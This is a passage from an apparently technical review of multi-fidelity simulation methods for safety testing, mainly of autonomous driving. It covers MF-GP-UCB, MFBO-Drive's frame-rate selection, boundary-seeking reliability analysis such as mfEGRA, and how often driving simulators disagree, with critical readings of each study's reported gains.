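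They also derive an upper bound on regret, the gap between the best high-fidelity value found so far and the true optimum. For large budgets, this bound is roughly the bound for a search with one simulator multiplied by the square root of the region's share of the scenario space, so if the region is a tenth of the space, the bound is about 0.32 times as large. The bound holds only after the search has used some of its budget on low-fidelity runs, and that amount grows as γ gets smaller. *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) also uses a threshold to choose the fidelity, and its bound approaches the single-simulator bound as the region grows to fill the space.

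The relative compute needed per run affects the choice of simulator only through the threshold γ. One formula that Kandasamy and colleagues discuss is γ = ζ·√(c_L/c_H), where c_L and c_H are the compute needed for one low-fidelity and one high-fidelity run. It is meant to keep the total compute used on low-fidelity runs from exceeding the total used on high-fidelity runs. With ζ = 0.5, γ is 0.16 when a high-fidelity run needs 10 times as much compute as a low-fidelity run, and 0.37 when it needs 1.8 times as much. The search therefore moves to the high-fidelity simulator sooner when the low-fidelity one saves little compute.

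In experiments, MF-GP-UCB did better than the other methods on five test functions, three machine-learning tuning tasks and one astrophysics problem. One of the other methods resembled search-then-replay, but replayed its points in order, starting with the most promising. It often got stuck near the optimum of the low-fidelity function. This is a rare direct comparison between adaptive allocation and a fixed schedule, but the schedule was weak because it reserved no high-fidelity runs for other regions.

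The advantage depended on the resources a low-fidelity run used as a share of those a high-fidelity run used. Kandasamy and colleagues raised this share from 1% to 50% on a test function with eight inputs. At 50%, the method did no better than a search with the high-fidelity function alone. The share was about 56% in the emergency-braking tests of Sorokin and colleagues.

### When the assumed difference is wrong

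MF-GP-UCB's main weakness is that it depends on ζ, which a tester rarely knows. ζ must be at least as large as the biggest disagreement between the simulators in any scenario, so a single perception failure can determine it. Dreossi and colleagues caused a drop from 12.41 to −24.38. If a simulator with perfect perception returned 12.41 in both cases, ζ would have to be at least 36.79. The high-fidelity region would then include every scenario with a low-fidelity value of up to 12.41, and the low-fidelity runs would rule out very few scenarios.

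Kandasamy and colleagues therefore estimate ζ during the search, starting at 1% of the range of the initial results. If a high-fidelity result differs from the low-fidelity prediction by more than ζ, the program runs the same scenario in the low-fidelity simulator. If the two actual results also differ by more than ζ, it raises ζ to twice the violation. The program also doubles γ when the search has run for more iterations than the cost ratio without moving up to the high-fidelity simulator.

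They tested this on a low-fidelity function that was the exact negative of the high-fidelity one. The search fell behind the single-function methods at first but eventually got close to the optimum. Almost any high-fidelity run would have exposed that disagreement, but a disagreement limited to a small region can go unnoticed. In the earlier example, passing scenarios score between 0 and 10 in both simulators, while real failures score −1 in the high-fidelity simulator and +1 in the low-fidelity one. The initial ζ is about 0.1, so the real failures get a lower limit of about 0.9 once the low-fidelity predictions are precise. The search runs scenarios with low-fidelity values near 0, where the simulators agree, so ζ never increases and the search never tests the failures in the high-fidelity simulator.

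*Adaptive multi-fidelity optimization with fast learning rates* (2026) describes a method that needs no information about how much the low- and high-fidelity functions disagree. The two functions can also be on different scales, as long as an increasing transformation brings the low-fidelity one close to the high-fidelity one. This helps when a simulator consistently overestimates robustness, but not when it ranks real failures among the safe scenarios. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) considers low-fidelity sources that become more accurate during the search. Its rule allows a limited number of further low-fidelity queries after the threshold.

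### Counting familiar states during a run

In *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Beard and Baheri switch simulators during a run. Their reinforcement-learning agent, the adversary, chooses disturbances as in adaptive stress testing. The method counts how often the adversary has tried each action in each state, and a state-action pair becomes "known" when it has enough samples.

Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sample average is far from the true value, determines how many samples are enough. Beard and Baheri set the allowed error at 0.25 and the probability of exceeding it at 0.5. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the usual form of the inequality then requires 12 samples. This is a loose standard, because the estimate could be off by more than 0.25 up to half the time.

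The adversary starts in the lowest-fidelity simulator and moves up after ten known pairs in a row. It moves back down after five unknown pairs in a row, but only if the current pair is also unknown in the lower simulator and some pair has become known since the last move up. The adversary therefore tends to try unfamiliar actions in simulators that need less computation.

The method also passes results in both directions between simulators, unlike the procedure of Koren and colleagues, which passes information only from low to high fidelity. When the adversary plans in a lower-fidelity simulator, it uses the highest-fidelity estimate available for each known pair. When it plans in a higher-fidelity one, the lower simulator's estimates guide it, provided the two simulators are similar enough. At the end, the method checks every failure against the highest-fidelity simulator and rejects those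 that could not happen there.

Another rule keeps the adversary from repeating the same failure. Once every pair in a run is known, the method finds the step where the best action is furthest ahead of the second best and lowers the reward for that best action. After enough reductions, the adversary tries something else.

Beard and Baheri tested the method on a four-by-four grid. The system under test moves towards a goal by a simple fixed rule, and the adversary tries to block it or collide with it. In the high-fidelity version, an agent standing in a puddle has only a 20% chance of moving where it intends to; the low-fidelity version leaves this out. Over 25 trials, the two-simulator adversary used far fewer high-fidelity samples early on than one trained only in the high-fidelity simulator, and it found up to about six times as many failures per sample. Once both had converged, they were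 about equally efficient. The largest reward reduction increased the number of failures found by up to 15%.

The study doesn't report running times or compute use for its two simulators, so the sixfold figure can't be read as a saving in compute. The test also provides little evidence about misleading low-fidelity results. The similarity check probably excluded nothing, because it allowed the simulators' value estimates to differ by up to 1,250, while a failure earned the adversary a reward of 50.

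A more basic weakness of counting samples is that it measures how precise an estimate is, not whether it is right. After 12 attempts to leave a puddle in the low-fidelity simulator, the adversary concludes that the move always succeeds, although its true chance of success is 20%. The adversary uses the same rule to switch to a higher-fidelity simulator whether or not the low-fidelity one is accurate, and only high-fidelity samples can correct the error.

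Counting samples also works only when states repeat. Two agents on 16 cells have 256 joint positions. With five possible moves, that gives 1,280 state-action pairs, and learning all of them in one simulator takes about 15,000 samples. In a driving simulator with continuous positions and speeds, an exact state almost never occurs twice, so every pair would stay unknown. Beard and Baheri acknowledge that their method works only for discrete problems and that its planning step limits the size of the environment.

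### Choosing the lowest frame rate that should give the same score

Some simulators have a setting that changes fidelity gradually. *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimisation with Continuous Approximations* (2017), the follow-up to MF-GP-UCB, fits one Gaussian process over both the input and a continuous fidelity setting. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to frame rate, the number of times per simulated second that the simulator updates the world and the car's actions. Their method, MFBO-Drive, chooses between 10, 20, 30 and 60 frames per second. They count these as 1, 2, 3 and 6 units of running time, because running time in their simulator, MetaDrive, was proportional to frame rate in a preliminary study.

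They grade each run with a driving score:

score = share of route completed × share of time in the correct lane × 0.65^(collisions with sidewalks) × 0.60^(collisions with vehicles).

A perfect run scores 1. A car that completes the route in its lane but hits one vehicle scores 0.60. The search minimizes the score. The lowest-scoring run does not have to involve a crash, because a car that gets stuck near the start also scores close to 0.

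After some random runs at random frame rates, MFBO-Drive chooses each run as follows.

1. Fit a surrogate model that predicts the score from the scenario and the frame rate.
2. Choose the scenario with the most promising predicted score at 60 FPS, allowing for uncertainty.
3. With probability ε, run it at 60 FPS.
4. Otherwise, start at 10 FPS and go up until the predicted score differs from the 60 FPS prediction by less than a limit e_max. Run the scenario at that frame rate.

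Suppose scenario A has a predicted score of 0.40 at 60 FPS with a standard deviation of 0.10, and scenario B has a predicted score of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B, so the search chooses B. The next table gives the predictions for B at each frame rate.

| Frame rate | Predicted score for B | Difference from 60 FPS | Cost |
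|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 60 | 0.45 | 0 | 6 |

If e_max is 0.05, the search runs B at 20 FPS, which takes 2 units of compute instead of 6. With ε = 0.1, it still has a 10% chance of running B at 60 FPS, so the expected compute is 2.4 units.

The paper's pseudocode would prevent the forced runs, because after setting the frame rate to 60 it continues into the loop that finds the lowest acceptable rate, and that loop always replaces the forced choice. The steps above follow the paper's prose instead. The program probably does too, since ε would otherwise have had no effect in the experiments.

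Osikowicz and colleagues added the forced runs because the standard method relied too heavily on low frame rates early in the search and settled on misleading scenarios. This probably happened because step 4 does not account for uncertainty. With few results, the surrogate cannot yet capture how frame rate affects the score, so it predicts nearly the same score at every rate and the search selects 10 FPS. MF-GP-UCB also begins with low-fidelity runs, but it adds ζ to allow for a difference between fidelities that has not yet been observed.

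Forced runs limit how long such a mistake is likely to last. With ε = 0.1, a search that makes 10 runs in a misleading region has a 65% chance of at least one forced run there, and after 22 runs the chance is 90%. However, if all other runs are at 10 FPS, the 10% of runs that the method forces to 60 FPS take up 40% of the total computation. Forced runs also go to scenarios that the surrogate already predicts to be promising, so they are unlikely to reveal a failure where it confidently predicts a good score.

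MFBO-Drive never runs the same scenario twice, so when a scenario scores badly at 10 FPS, it does not rerun it at 60 FPS during the search. A tester who wants confirmed failures has to do those 60 FPS runs afterwards.

### How much the frame rate matters

To see whether low frame rates were usable, Osikowicz and colleagues ran 1,000 random scenarios at all four rates. For 92.5% of them, the score changed by less than 0.05 from one frame rate to the next. They conclude that fidelity does not affect these scenarios, but three changes of just under 0.05 could add up to nearly 0.15 between 10 and 60 FPS.

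The paper also averages over random scenarios and gives no separate figure for failures, which matter most to a tester. If most scenarios go well at every frame rate, the 75 sensitive ones could include many of the failures. Osikowicz and colleagues found no obvious feature, such as road shape, that distinguished sensitive scenarios from the rest. They see this as a reason to let a model learn the difference, but it may also mean the difference is hard to learn.

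They then compared six surrogates on these 4,000 results, using the default settings of a standard software library.

| Surrogate | R² |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.833 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.604 |
| Ridge regression | 0.402 |
| Elastic net | 0.075 |
| Lasso | 0.043 |
| Gaussian process | −20.723 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and MFBO-Drive uses the spread of those predictions to measure uncertainty. A negative R² means that the Gaussian process did worse than always predicting the average score. Each scenario in MFBO-Drive is a list of 461 numbers, many of them codes for categories such as road type, and Gaussian processes usually need fewer than 20 inputs. The result is therefore weak evidence about the searches of Shahrooei and colleagues, which varied between four and nine parameters.

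The random forest's 0.833 may be too high. Osikowicz and colleagues trained each model on nine tenths of the results and tested it on the rest, with random splits. If they split individual results instead of whole scenarios, about 99.9% of the test results had the same scenario in the training data at another frame rate. Since the score rarely changes much with frame rate, the forest could do well by recognising the scenario. It couldn't do this during a search, because a search runs each scenario only once.

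### What the 16.8% gain measures

For the main comparison, Osikowicz and colleagues ran 100,000 scenarios at 60 FPS to find the one with the lowest score. They then gave each search method 600 units, enough for 100 runs at 60 FPS or 600 runs at 10 FPS, and repeated each search 50 times. They compared MFBO-Drive, with ε = 0.1, with random search and with Bayesian optimisation using the same random forest, both run only at 60 FPS. They defined regret as the 60 FPS score of the best scenario found minus the lowest score among the 100,000 scenarios.

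The 16.8% compares the areas under the curves of regret against budget for MFBO-Drive and single-fidelity Bayesian optimisation. It means that MFBO-Drive's average regret over the whole search was 16.8% lower, which could be a drop from 0.300 to about 0.250, for example. The gain over random search was 36.7%. An earlier version of the paper by Osikowicz and colleagues interprets the 16.8% as finding the same critical scenarios with less of the budget, but the area does not show how much sooner a search finds a given scenario or how many failures it finds.

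The table shows the probability that MFBO-Drive had lower regret than each alternative after a given part of the budget, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Budget used | Against random search | Against single-fidelity search | p-value, single-fidelity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.703 | 0.677 | 0.002 |
| 200 | 0.697 | 0.597 | 0.094 |
| 300 | 0.715 | 0.533 | 0.568 |
| 400 | 0.665 | 0.489 | 0.847 |
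| 500 | 0.656 | 0.479 | 0.722 |
| 600 | 0.693 | 0.475 | 0.674 |

MFBO-Drive's advantage over random search was statistically significant throughout. Its advantage over single-fidelity search was significant only at 100 units and had disappeared by 400. The overall percentage therefore depends on when the search stops, and a longer search with no further difference between the methods would have reduced it. Dovonon and Zeitler (2023), in *Long-run Behaviour of Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimisation*, investigate whether multi-fidelity methods eventually do worse than single-fidelity ones, which would be especially harmful if users could not tell when that begins. MFBO-Drive was not significantly worse than single-fidelity search by the end of the budget.

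Part of MFBO-Drive's early advantage may come from running more random scenarios at the start rather than from choosing frame rates well. Both Bayesian searches used their first 60 units on random scenarios. The single-fidelity search ran these at 60 FPS, which allowed 10 scenarios. MFBO-Drive chose its frame rates at random in this phase and used an average of 3 units per scenario, so it could run about 20. The only significant difference was at 100 units, by which point the single-fidelity search had run about 16 scenarios in total.

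Two more baselines would have separated these effects: a search that keeps choosing frame rates at random, and one that uses only 10 FPS and then reruns its best scenarios at 60. The second might do very well if 92.5% of scenarios really are insensitive to frame rate, since it could try several hundred scenarios within the budget. Without these comparisons, the 16.8% is evidence that low-frame-rate runs help, but not that choosing them adaptively does.

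### The effect of forcing more runs

Varying ε between 0 and 0.5 made no significant difference to the final regret. Compared with ε = 0.1, average regret over the whole search was about 8% lower with no forced runs (ε = 0) and about 22% higher with ε = 0.5. The paper's table prints these percentages with the opposite sign from its main comparison, but its text and the other statistics support this reading. Changing the share of the budget for random initial runs from 10% to 5%, 15% or 20% also made no significant difference.

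Forced runs were meant to counter over-reliance on low frame rates, but they did not improve average performance. Osikowicz and colleagues still recommend ε = 0.1 because some searches became unstable without forced runs. Preventing an occasional bad search could justify a somewhat worse average, but they do not report how many searches were unstable. Forced runs may also be more useful with simulators that disagree more often than MetaDrive does at different frame rates.

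### A fast simulator and a simple driver

MetaDrive is fast enough that Osikowicz and colleagues could run all 100,000 scenarios at 60 FPS, so a tester using it has little need to avoid 100 runs. Their study is useful mainly as a trial for slower simulators. They estimate that repeating it at one minute per scenario would take 160 days of computing.

The sixfold difference in run time may not carry over to those simulators. Osikowicz and colleagues note that restarting a simulator between runs can add a fixed amount of time. If a restart took as long as one 10 FPS run, the ratio of total time at 60 FPS to total time at 10 FPS would drop from 6 to 3.5. Blocked traffic can also make a scenario take longer at any frame rate. Their budget also excludes the time needed to fit the surrogate and choose the next run. That time is negligible when a simulation takes minutes but may not be when it takes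 seconds.

The driving agent was a small neural network that comes with MetaDrive. It receives distance readings from simulated laser sensors and lane-line detectors, and does not interpret camera images. Lowering the frame rate makes the agent act less often, whereas a simulator that supplies the true positions of obstacles removes a stage of perception. The 92.5% agreement is therefore weak evidence of how often two simulators would agree for a driving stack that can fail by misreading an image.

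## Concentrating expensive runs near the boundary of a failure region

A search for the lowest robustness value favors scenarios that fail by a wide margin over those that fail narrowly. But an engineer deciding at which speeds a brake is safe most needs the narrow failures, because they show where safe operation ends. The best place for high-fidelity runs therefore depends on what the tester wants to learn.

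### One failure, several failures or a map

A tester may want a single failure, several failures with different causes, or a map of the region where failures occur, perhaps to estimate how likely they are. Suppose the car's speed is the only parameter in a braking test and ranges from 0 to 60 km/h. The automatic brake switches off below about 10 km/h, and the car cannot stop in time above about 45 km/h. Both simulators show these failures. After some runs, a surrogate model predicts the following high-fidelity robustness values.

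| Speed (km/h) | Predicted value | Standard deviation | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.00003 |
| 45 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 60 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.999 |

A tester who wants one failure runs 60 km/h in the high-fidelity simulator, almost certainly sees the car fail, and stops testing. A search for the single worst scenario would also start at 60 km/h. A tester who wants failures with different causes then tries 5 km/h, where a failure is less certain but would have another cause. More runs at 50 or 55 km/h would mostly show again that the car cannot brake in time.

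The most useful runs for mapping the failure region are near 10 and 45 km/h, where a pass and a failure are equally likely. If all speeds are equally common, the car fails in 42% of scenarios. Placing the upper boundary at 48 km/h instead of 45 would lower that estimate to 37%, but changing the value at 60 km/h from −1.5 to −3 would not affect it.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that estimating the failure probability also serves the simpler goals, since the search finds failures along the way. But estimating the probability is a slow way to find a single failure, because about half the runs at the boundary pass, while a run at 60 km/h almost always fails.

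### Scoring scenarios by how close they are to the boundary

A boundary-seeking acquisition function favours scenarios whose predicted robustness value is close to zero and still uncertain. A common one, the expected feasibility function, is

EFF(e) = E[ max( ε − |ρ_H(e)|, 0 ) ], with ε = 2σ_H(e),

where ρ_H(e) is the high-fidelity value of scenario e, σ_H(e) is the standard deviation of its prediction, and E averages over the values that the surrogate considers possible. A value of exactly zero earns the full ε, and a value more than ε from zero earns nothing.

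In the example, the score is 0.61 at both 10 km/h and 45 km/h, 0.46 at 5 km/h, 0.04 at 60 km/h and 0.004 at 30 km/h. If a run at 45 km/h leaves the prediction at zero but reduces its standard deviation to 0.1, the score there drops to 0.12 and the search moves to the other boundary, at 10 km/h.

The search must also choose a simulator. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) describes the ideal rule as choosing the run that most reduces uncertainty about the target quantity per unit of computation. A simplified version uses the reduction in the score instead. Suppose the variance of 0.25 at 45 km/h consists of 0.16 from uncertainty about the low-fidelity result and 0.09 from uncertainty about the gap between the simulators. A high-fidelity run removes both parts and reduces the score from 0.61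 to 0. A low-fidelity run removes only the first part and reduces the score to 0.26 on average. The low-fidelity run is the better choice if a high-fidelity run takes more than about 1.7 times as much computation.

After that run, only a high-fidelity run can further reduce the score at 45 km/h, but at 30 km/h a high-fidelity run could reduce it by only 0.004. Low-fidelity runs therefore spread over the scenario space, while high-fidelity runs concentrate at the boundary.

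### Choosing the location first and the model second

*mfEGRA* (Chaudhuri, Marques and Willcox, 2019) extends an earlier single-model method, efficient global reliability analysis, to several models. Its surrogate describes each low-fidelity model as the high-fidelity model plus a separate error, so the low-fidelity models don't need to be ranked against each other.

1. Run every model at 10 or 15 points spread over the input space, and fit the surrogate.
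2. Choose the point with the highest expected feasibility.
3. For each model, calculate how much a run at that point should change the high-fidelity predictions across the whole space. Weight each change by the expected feasibility where it occurs, add the results, and divide by the model's cost.
4. Run the model with the highest total. If it is the high-fidelity model, run all the cheaper ones at the same point too.
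5. Update the surrogate and return to step 2, until no point has an expected feasibility above 10⁻¹⁰.

The weights in step 3 direct the search towards the boundary. Without them, a model could score well by improving predictions in clearly safe regions. In 100 trials on a test function, the weighted versions estimated the failure probability more accurately than the unweighted one.

Splitting the decision makes it quick to calculate, since step 3 compares only a few models at one point. However, the method never checks whether a low-fidelity run at another point would be a better use of compute.

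Chaudhuri and colleagues tested it on a formula with two inputs and on an acoustic horn, a flared channel for sound that counts as failing when it reflects too much sound back. The table gives the computation needed to bring the median error in the estimated failure probability below 0.1%, measured as the equivalent number of high-fidelity runs.

| Test problem | Failure probability | Several models | High-fidelity model only | Saving |
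|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, two inputs | 0.30 | 26 | 48 | 46% |
| Horn, three inputs | 0.38 | 19 | 25 | 24% |
| Horn, three inputs, search limited to 100,000 random points | 0.38 | 12 | 22 | 45% |
| Horn, four inputs, search limited in the same way | 0.0072 | 25 | 48 | 48% |

Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute the smaller saving of 24% to the speed of the horn's low-fidelity model, which ran 40 times as fast as the high-fidelity one, while the low-fidelity versions of the formula were treated as 100 and 1,000 times as fast. But in one search on the three-input horn, the method made 31 high-fidelity and 76 low-fidelity runs, so the low-fidelity runs took only about 6% of the total computing time. Even if they had taken no time, the saving would have been little larger. The same pair of models also gave a 45% saving when the search was limited to random points. When the low-fidelity model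 is this fast, the saving depends mostly on how many high-fidelity runs the search still needs to locate the boundary.

The compute used by low-fidelity runs would matter more with driving simulators. Sorokin and colleagues found that a high-fidelity run of emergency braking used 1.8 times as much compute as a low-fidelity one. At that ratio, 76 low-fidelity runs would use as much compute as 42 high-fidelity runs, although the method would then choose fewer low-fidelity runs.

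These are engineering reliability problems with no learned controller or perception. The horn's output comes from equations for sound waves, and the surrogate relies on nearby inputs giving similar outputs. Three of the four failure probabilities are also high for a safety test, or close to 50%.

In *CAMERA*, Renganathan, Rao and Navon (2022) present a more general method for turning any single-model boundary score into one for several models. The method can also handle a continuous fidelity setting. They apply it to a turbine blade and an aircraft wing.

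### Estimating the accident rate of a car

*An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (Gong, Feng and Pan, 2022) applies the idea to driving. In its scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the car under test and continues at 20 metres per second. The scenario has two parameters, the gap between the vehicles at the moment of the cut-in and the rate at which that gap is changing. The output is the smallest gap over the next ten seconds, and a gap below 3 metres counts as an accident. The frequency of each pair of parameter values comes from 414,770 cut-ins recorded on real roads.

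Their surrogate is the autoregressive model with η fixed at 1. The search tries to reduce the uncertainty in the accident rate, which it measures by

U = ∫ √( P(e) · (1 − P(e)) ) · p(e) de,

where P(e) is the predicted probability of an accident in scenario e and p(e) is how often the scenario occurs in traffic. The square root is 0.5 at the boundary and close to zero where the surrogate is almost sure of the verdict. For each simulator, the method finds the scenario whose run should reduce U the most. It then divides each reduction by the cost of the run and chooses the better of the two. To keep the calculation short, it assumes that the run will return exactly the value the surrogate predicts.

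The factor p(e) directs the search toward estimating the accident rate rather than finding different failures. In the braking example, if cars drove at 10 km/h ten times as often as at 45 km/h, uncertainty at the lower boundary would count ten times as much as uncertainty at the upper one. A failure in rare traffic conditions could stay poorly mapped because it hardly affects the rate.

Gong and colleagues varied fidelity by changing the simulator's time step. The high-fidelity version updates every 0.2 seconds, and each low-fidelity version has a longer step and needs proportionally less computation. The table gives computation in units of one high-fidelity run. The fourth column shows how much was needed for the middle 70% of repeated searches to come within 10% of the true accident rate, and the last column shows how much was needed for the median search to do so.

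| Low-fidelity time step (seconds) | Error in accident rate if used alone | Low-fidelity runs per high-fidelity run | Cost, middle 70% of searches | Cost, median search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, high fidelity only | – | – | 82 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 6.6 | 42 | 30 |
| 1 | 19% | 6.2 | 38 | 22 |
| 2 | 25% | 8.2 | 39 | 23 |
| 5 | 217% | 4.1 | over 60 | 35 |

With the first three low-fidelity versions, the search needed about half the computation to reach the same error. The saving at a time step of 0.5 seconds is notable because a high-fidelity run took only 2.5 times as much computation as a low-fidelity one, whereas the rule of thumb from the chemistry studies is a ratio of at least ten. However, the low-fidelity simulator was unusually accurate here, and the search covered only two parameters, which is easy for a Gaussian process.

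The version with a 5-second step produces a region of false accidents. Each run takes a twenty-fifth of the computation of a high-fidelity run, but the search used fewer of them per high-fidelity run than with any other version, so the rule did respond to their poor quality. However, the search started with 200 of these runs, which made the surrogate badly wrong. Gong and colleagues suggest that a different mix of initial runs could help. Their two-simulator searches stopped at 60 units, so it is unclear whether the search with this version would have needed fewer than the 82 units that the high-fidelity search used.

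In a typical search with the 1-second version, most of the adaptive high-fidelity runs were close to the accident boundary, while the low-fidelity runs were scattered. The savings are based on an assumed difference in compute, since both simulators only integrate a short equation. The car has no learned component and follows the intelligent driver model, the type of formula that Koren and colleagues also used. Gong and colleagues propose pairing CARLA with the simpler traffic simulator SUMO, but did not test this pairing.

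### Little evidence on learned systems

The closest application to learned perception, by Moss and colleagues, uses only one simulator. They tested a neural network that detects runways in images from an approaching aircraft. They varied the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and each run returned only a detection or a miss. Because the runs gave no robustness value, the surrogate predicts the probability of failure f, and the boundary score is based on f(1 − f), which is highest at f = 0.5. The method alternates between this score, one that explores uncertain scenarios, and one that samples likely failures. The surrogate's kernel allows neighbouring scenarios to differ sharply, so it suits a network with isolated errors better than the smooth kernels in most of the two-simulator studies.

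Newer work leaves the same gap. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a company preprint, ran 20,000 evenly spread tests of robot arms that pick up and place objects, then 10,000 more in the region where the success rate was between 30% and 70%. All of these tests used one simulator and a scripted controller. It tested seven learned models on only 68 fixed scenarios, and they failed every one, so there was no boundary between passing and failing to find.

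Recent two-fidelity methods mostly use machine learning in the low-fidelity model, not in the system under test. *Adaptive Machine Learning-Driven Multi-Fidelity Stratified Sampling for Failure Analysis* (2025) trains a fast substitute for a simulation, and *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Cheng and Doostan, 2025) uses a neural network as the low-fidelity version of a heat equation. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine two simulators, a boundary-seeking search and a learned system under test. The savings of about a half come from smooth problems with few inputs, so they may not carry over to a driving stack that reads camera images.

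### Failure regions that the cheap simulator cannot show

A boundary search refines failure regions that the surrogate already predicts may exist. In the braking example, suppose the car's camera network also misses the pedestrian between 28 and 32 km/h, because at those speeds the pedestrian first appears in front of a confusing background. The low-fidelity simulator gives the car the pedestrian's true position, so the car passes the test by a wide margin in that simulator.

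At 30 km/h the boundary score was only 0.004, and low-fidelity runs nearby reduce it further, which makes the missing region less likely to receive a high-fidelity run. Once only the gap between the simulators is uncertain, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the score is below one millionth. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the score would be below the level at which mfEGRA stops. The search can therefore locate the boundaries at 10 and 45 km/h very precisely and still report a failure rate of 42%, when the true rate is 48%.

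Reserving some high-fidelity runs for randomly chosen scenarios helps, because the surrogate does not influence the choice. If the hidden region covers a fraction h of the scenarios, n random runs all miss it with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. The table assumes that the failure occurs in one fifteenth of the range of each parameter that affects it, as in the speed example.

| Parameters that must take particular values | Share of scenarios | Chance that ten random runs find it | Random runs for a 95% chance |
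|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 15 | 50% | 44 |
| 2 | 1 in 225 | 4% | 673 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,375 | 0.3% | about 10,100 |

A single random run that lands in a hidden failure region may be enough to reveal the rest of it. After a failure at 30 km/h, the surrogate's predictions at neighbouring speeds become uncertain, and the boundary search can map the region from there. But any finite number of random runs can still miss the region. If ten random runs all pass, the tester can be 95% confident only that no hidden region covers more than about 26% of the scenarios.

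An exploration term directs runs to wherever the prediction is most uncertain, even if the predicted value is far from zero. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) treats exploration and boundary refinement as separate objectives and looks for good compromises between them, but it uses test functions with a single model. With two simulators, exploration relies on the surrogate's assumption about the gap between them, a weakness that random runs avoid. If the simulators agree at 20 and 40 km/h and the surrogate assumes that the gap changes slowly, its uncertainty will also be low at 30 km/h, even if the simulators disagree there. A score based on the distance to the nearest high-fidelity run would not rely on that assumption, but it too would need many runs to cover several parameters.

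Some methods are proven to find every failure region eventually. Renganathan and colleagues show that their surrogate converges to the true function as the number of runs grows without limit. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) adds exploratory runs so that, in the limit, some run falls arbitrarily close to every scenario. It also uses the expensive runs to correct the surrogate's estimate of the failure probability. Such a correction can be right on average but wrong in a particular test. With ten random runs in the speed example, it would add the missing 7 percentage points on average, but half the time it would add nothing because no run would land between 28 and 32 km/h.

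Knowing what the low-fidelity simulator leaves out can reduce the number of random high-fidelity runs needed to find a failure. For instance, Dreossi and colleagues used a substitute classifier that is always wrong. A misread image cannot cause a failure in scenarios that are safe even with this substitute, so the random high-fidelity runs can go to the remaining scenarios. If those are half of the total, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance in the first row of the table drops from 44 to 21. However, the substitute covers only the errors it imitates. A substitute that never detects pedestrians won't reveal failures in which the network detects a pedestrian who isn't there and brakes in front of a following truck.

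## Predicting whether two simulators will agree on a scenario

The searches described so far choose a simulator by predicting scores or robustness values. A tester who needs only a correct verdict can instead predict whether the two simulators will give the same verdict on a scenario, which is a simpler prediction. If they will, the low-fidelity run is enough. This works only if disagreements follow a pattern that a model can learn from past runs.

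### How often driving simulators disagree

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a pedestrian-warning system called PeVi in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a minimal scene, a straight road with one crossing pedestrian, and ran 40 searches in each simulator for collisions and near misses. They counted a collision or near miss as a failure if PeVi did not detect the pedestrian. The PreScan searches found 229 failures, but only 78 of them (34%) were still failures in Pro-SiVIC. In 45 of the others, PeVi detected the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC, and in the remaining 106 the car and the pedestrian never came dangerously close. Of the 236 failures found in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) also occurred in PreScan.

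Across both passes and failures, the simulators agreed on 53% of the 400 scenarios from the PreScan searches and on 94% of the 400 from the Pro-SiVIC searches. The rate of agreement therefore depends on which scenarios the tester runs, and a model that learns to predict agreement from one set of scenarios may be wrong about another.

Simulators can also give different results for systems that steer by neural network. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) tested lane-keeping networks in two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, and in a digital twin, a simulator built to reproduce one particular vehicle, here a small electric car. For a network called Dave-2, the failure probabilities on different kinds of road in BeamNG had a correlation of 0.65 with those in the digital twin. The correlation was 0.58 for Udacity, and multiplying the two simulators' failure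 probabilities raised it to 0.71. On one kind of road with three bends, Dave-2 failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG or the digital twin, so the product was correctly zero. The product would also be zero if BeamNG had missed a real failure, so this method removes false alarms at the risk of adding missed failures.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran every scenario in two simulators during the search and favoured those that failed in both. They then reran a sample of the failures in simulators the search had not used. In these reruns, 47% of the failures from searches with one simulator recurred in the other two, and 70% of those from searches with two recurred in the third. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the second group had already failed in two of the three simulators.

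In the ensemble study, Sorokin and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict disagreements for each of three lane-keeping networks, using between 766 and 1,162 past scenarios. They discarded any new scenario with a predicted probability of disagreement above 0.7. For one network, this doubled the average number of failures that recurred in the third simulator, from 4.1 to 8.3. For the other two, it made little difference (23.0 to 25.3 and 15.5 to 15.8). The scenarios predicted to cause disagreement lay mostly between the roads that passed and the roads that failed.

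Discarding scenarios on which simulators disagree makes sense if the tester trusts no simulator more than another. If the high-fidelity simulator is the reference, a disagreement may mean that the low-fidelity simulator missed a real failure, so the scenario is worth running at high fidelity.

### How SimFusion chooses a simulator

SimFusion follows that reasoning. Sorokin and colleagues designed it to work in two phases, with all the learning in the first.

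1. Run a set of scenarios in both simulators and label each one "agree" or "disagree", depending on whether the two verdicts match.
2. Train a classifier that takes the scenario's parameters and returns the probability of agreement.
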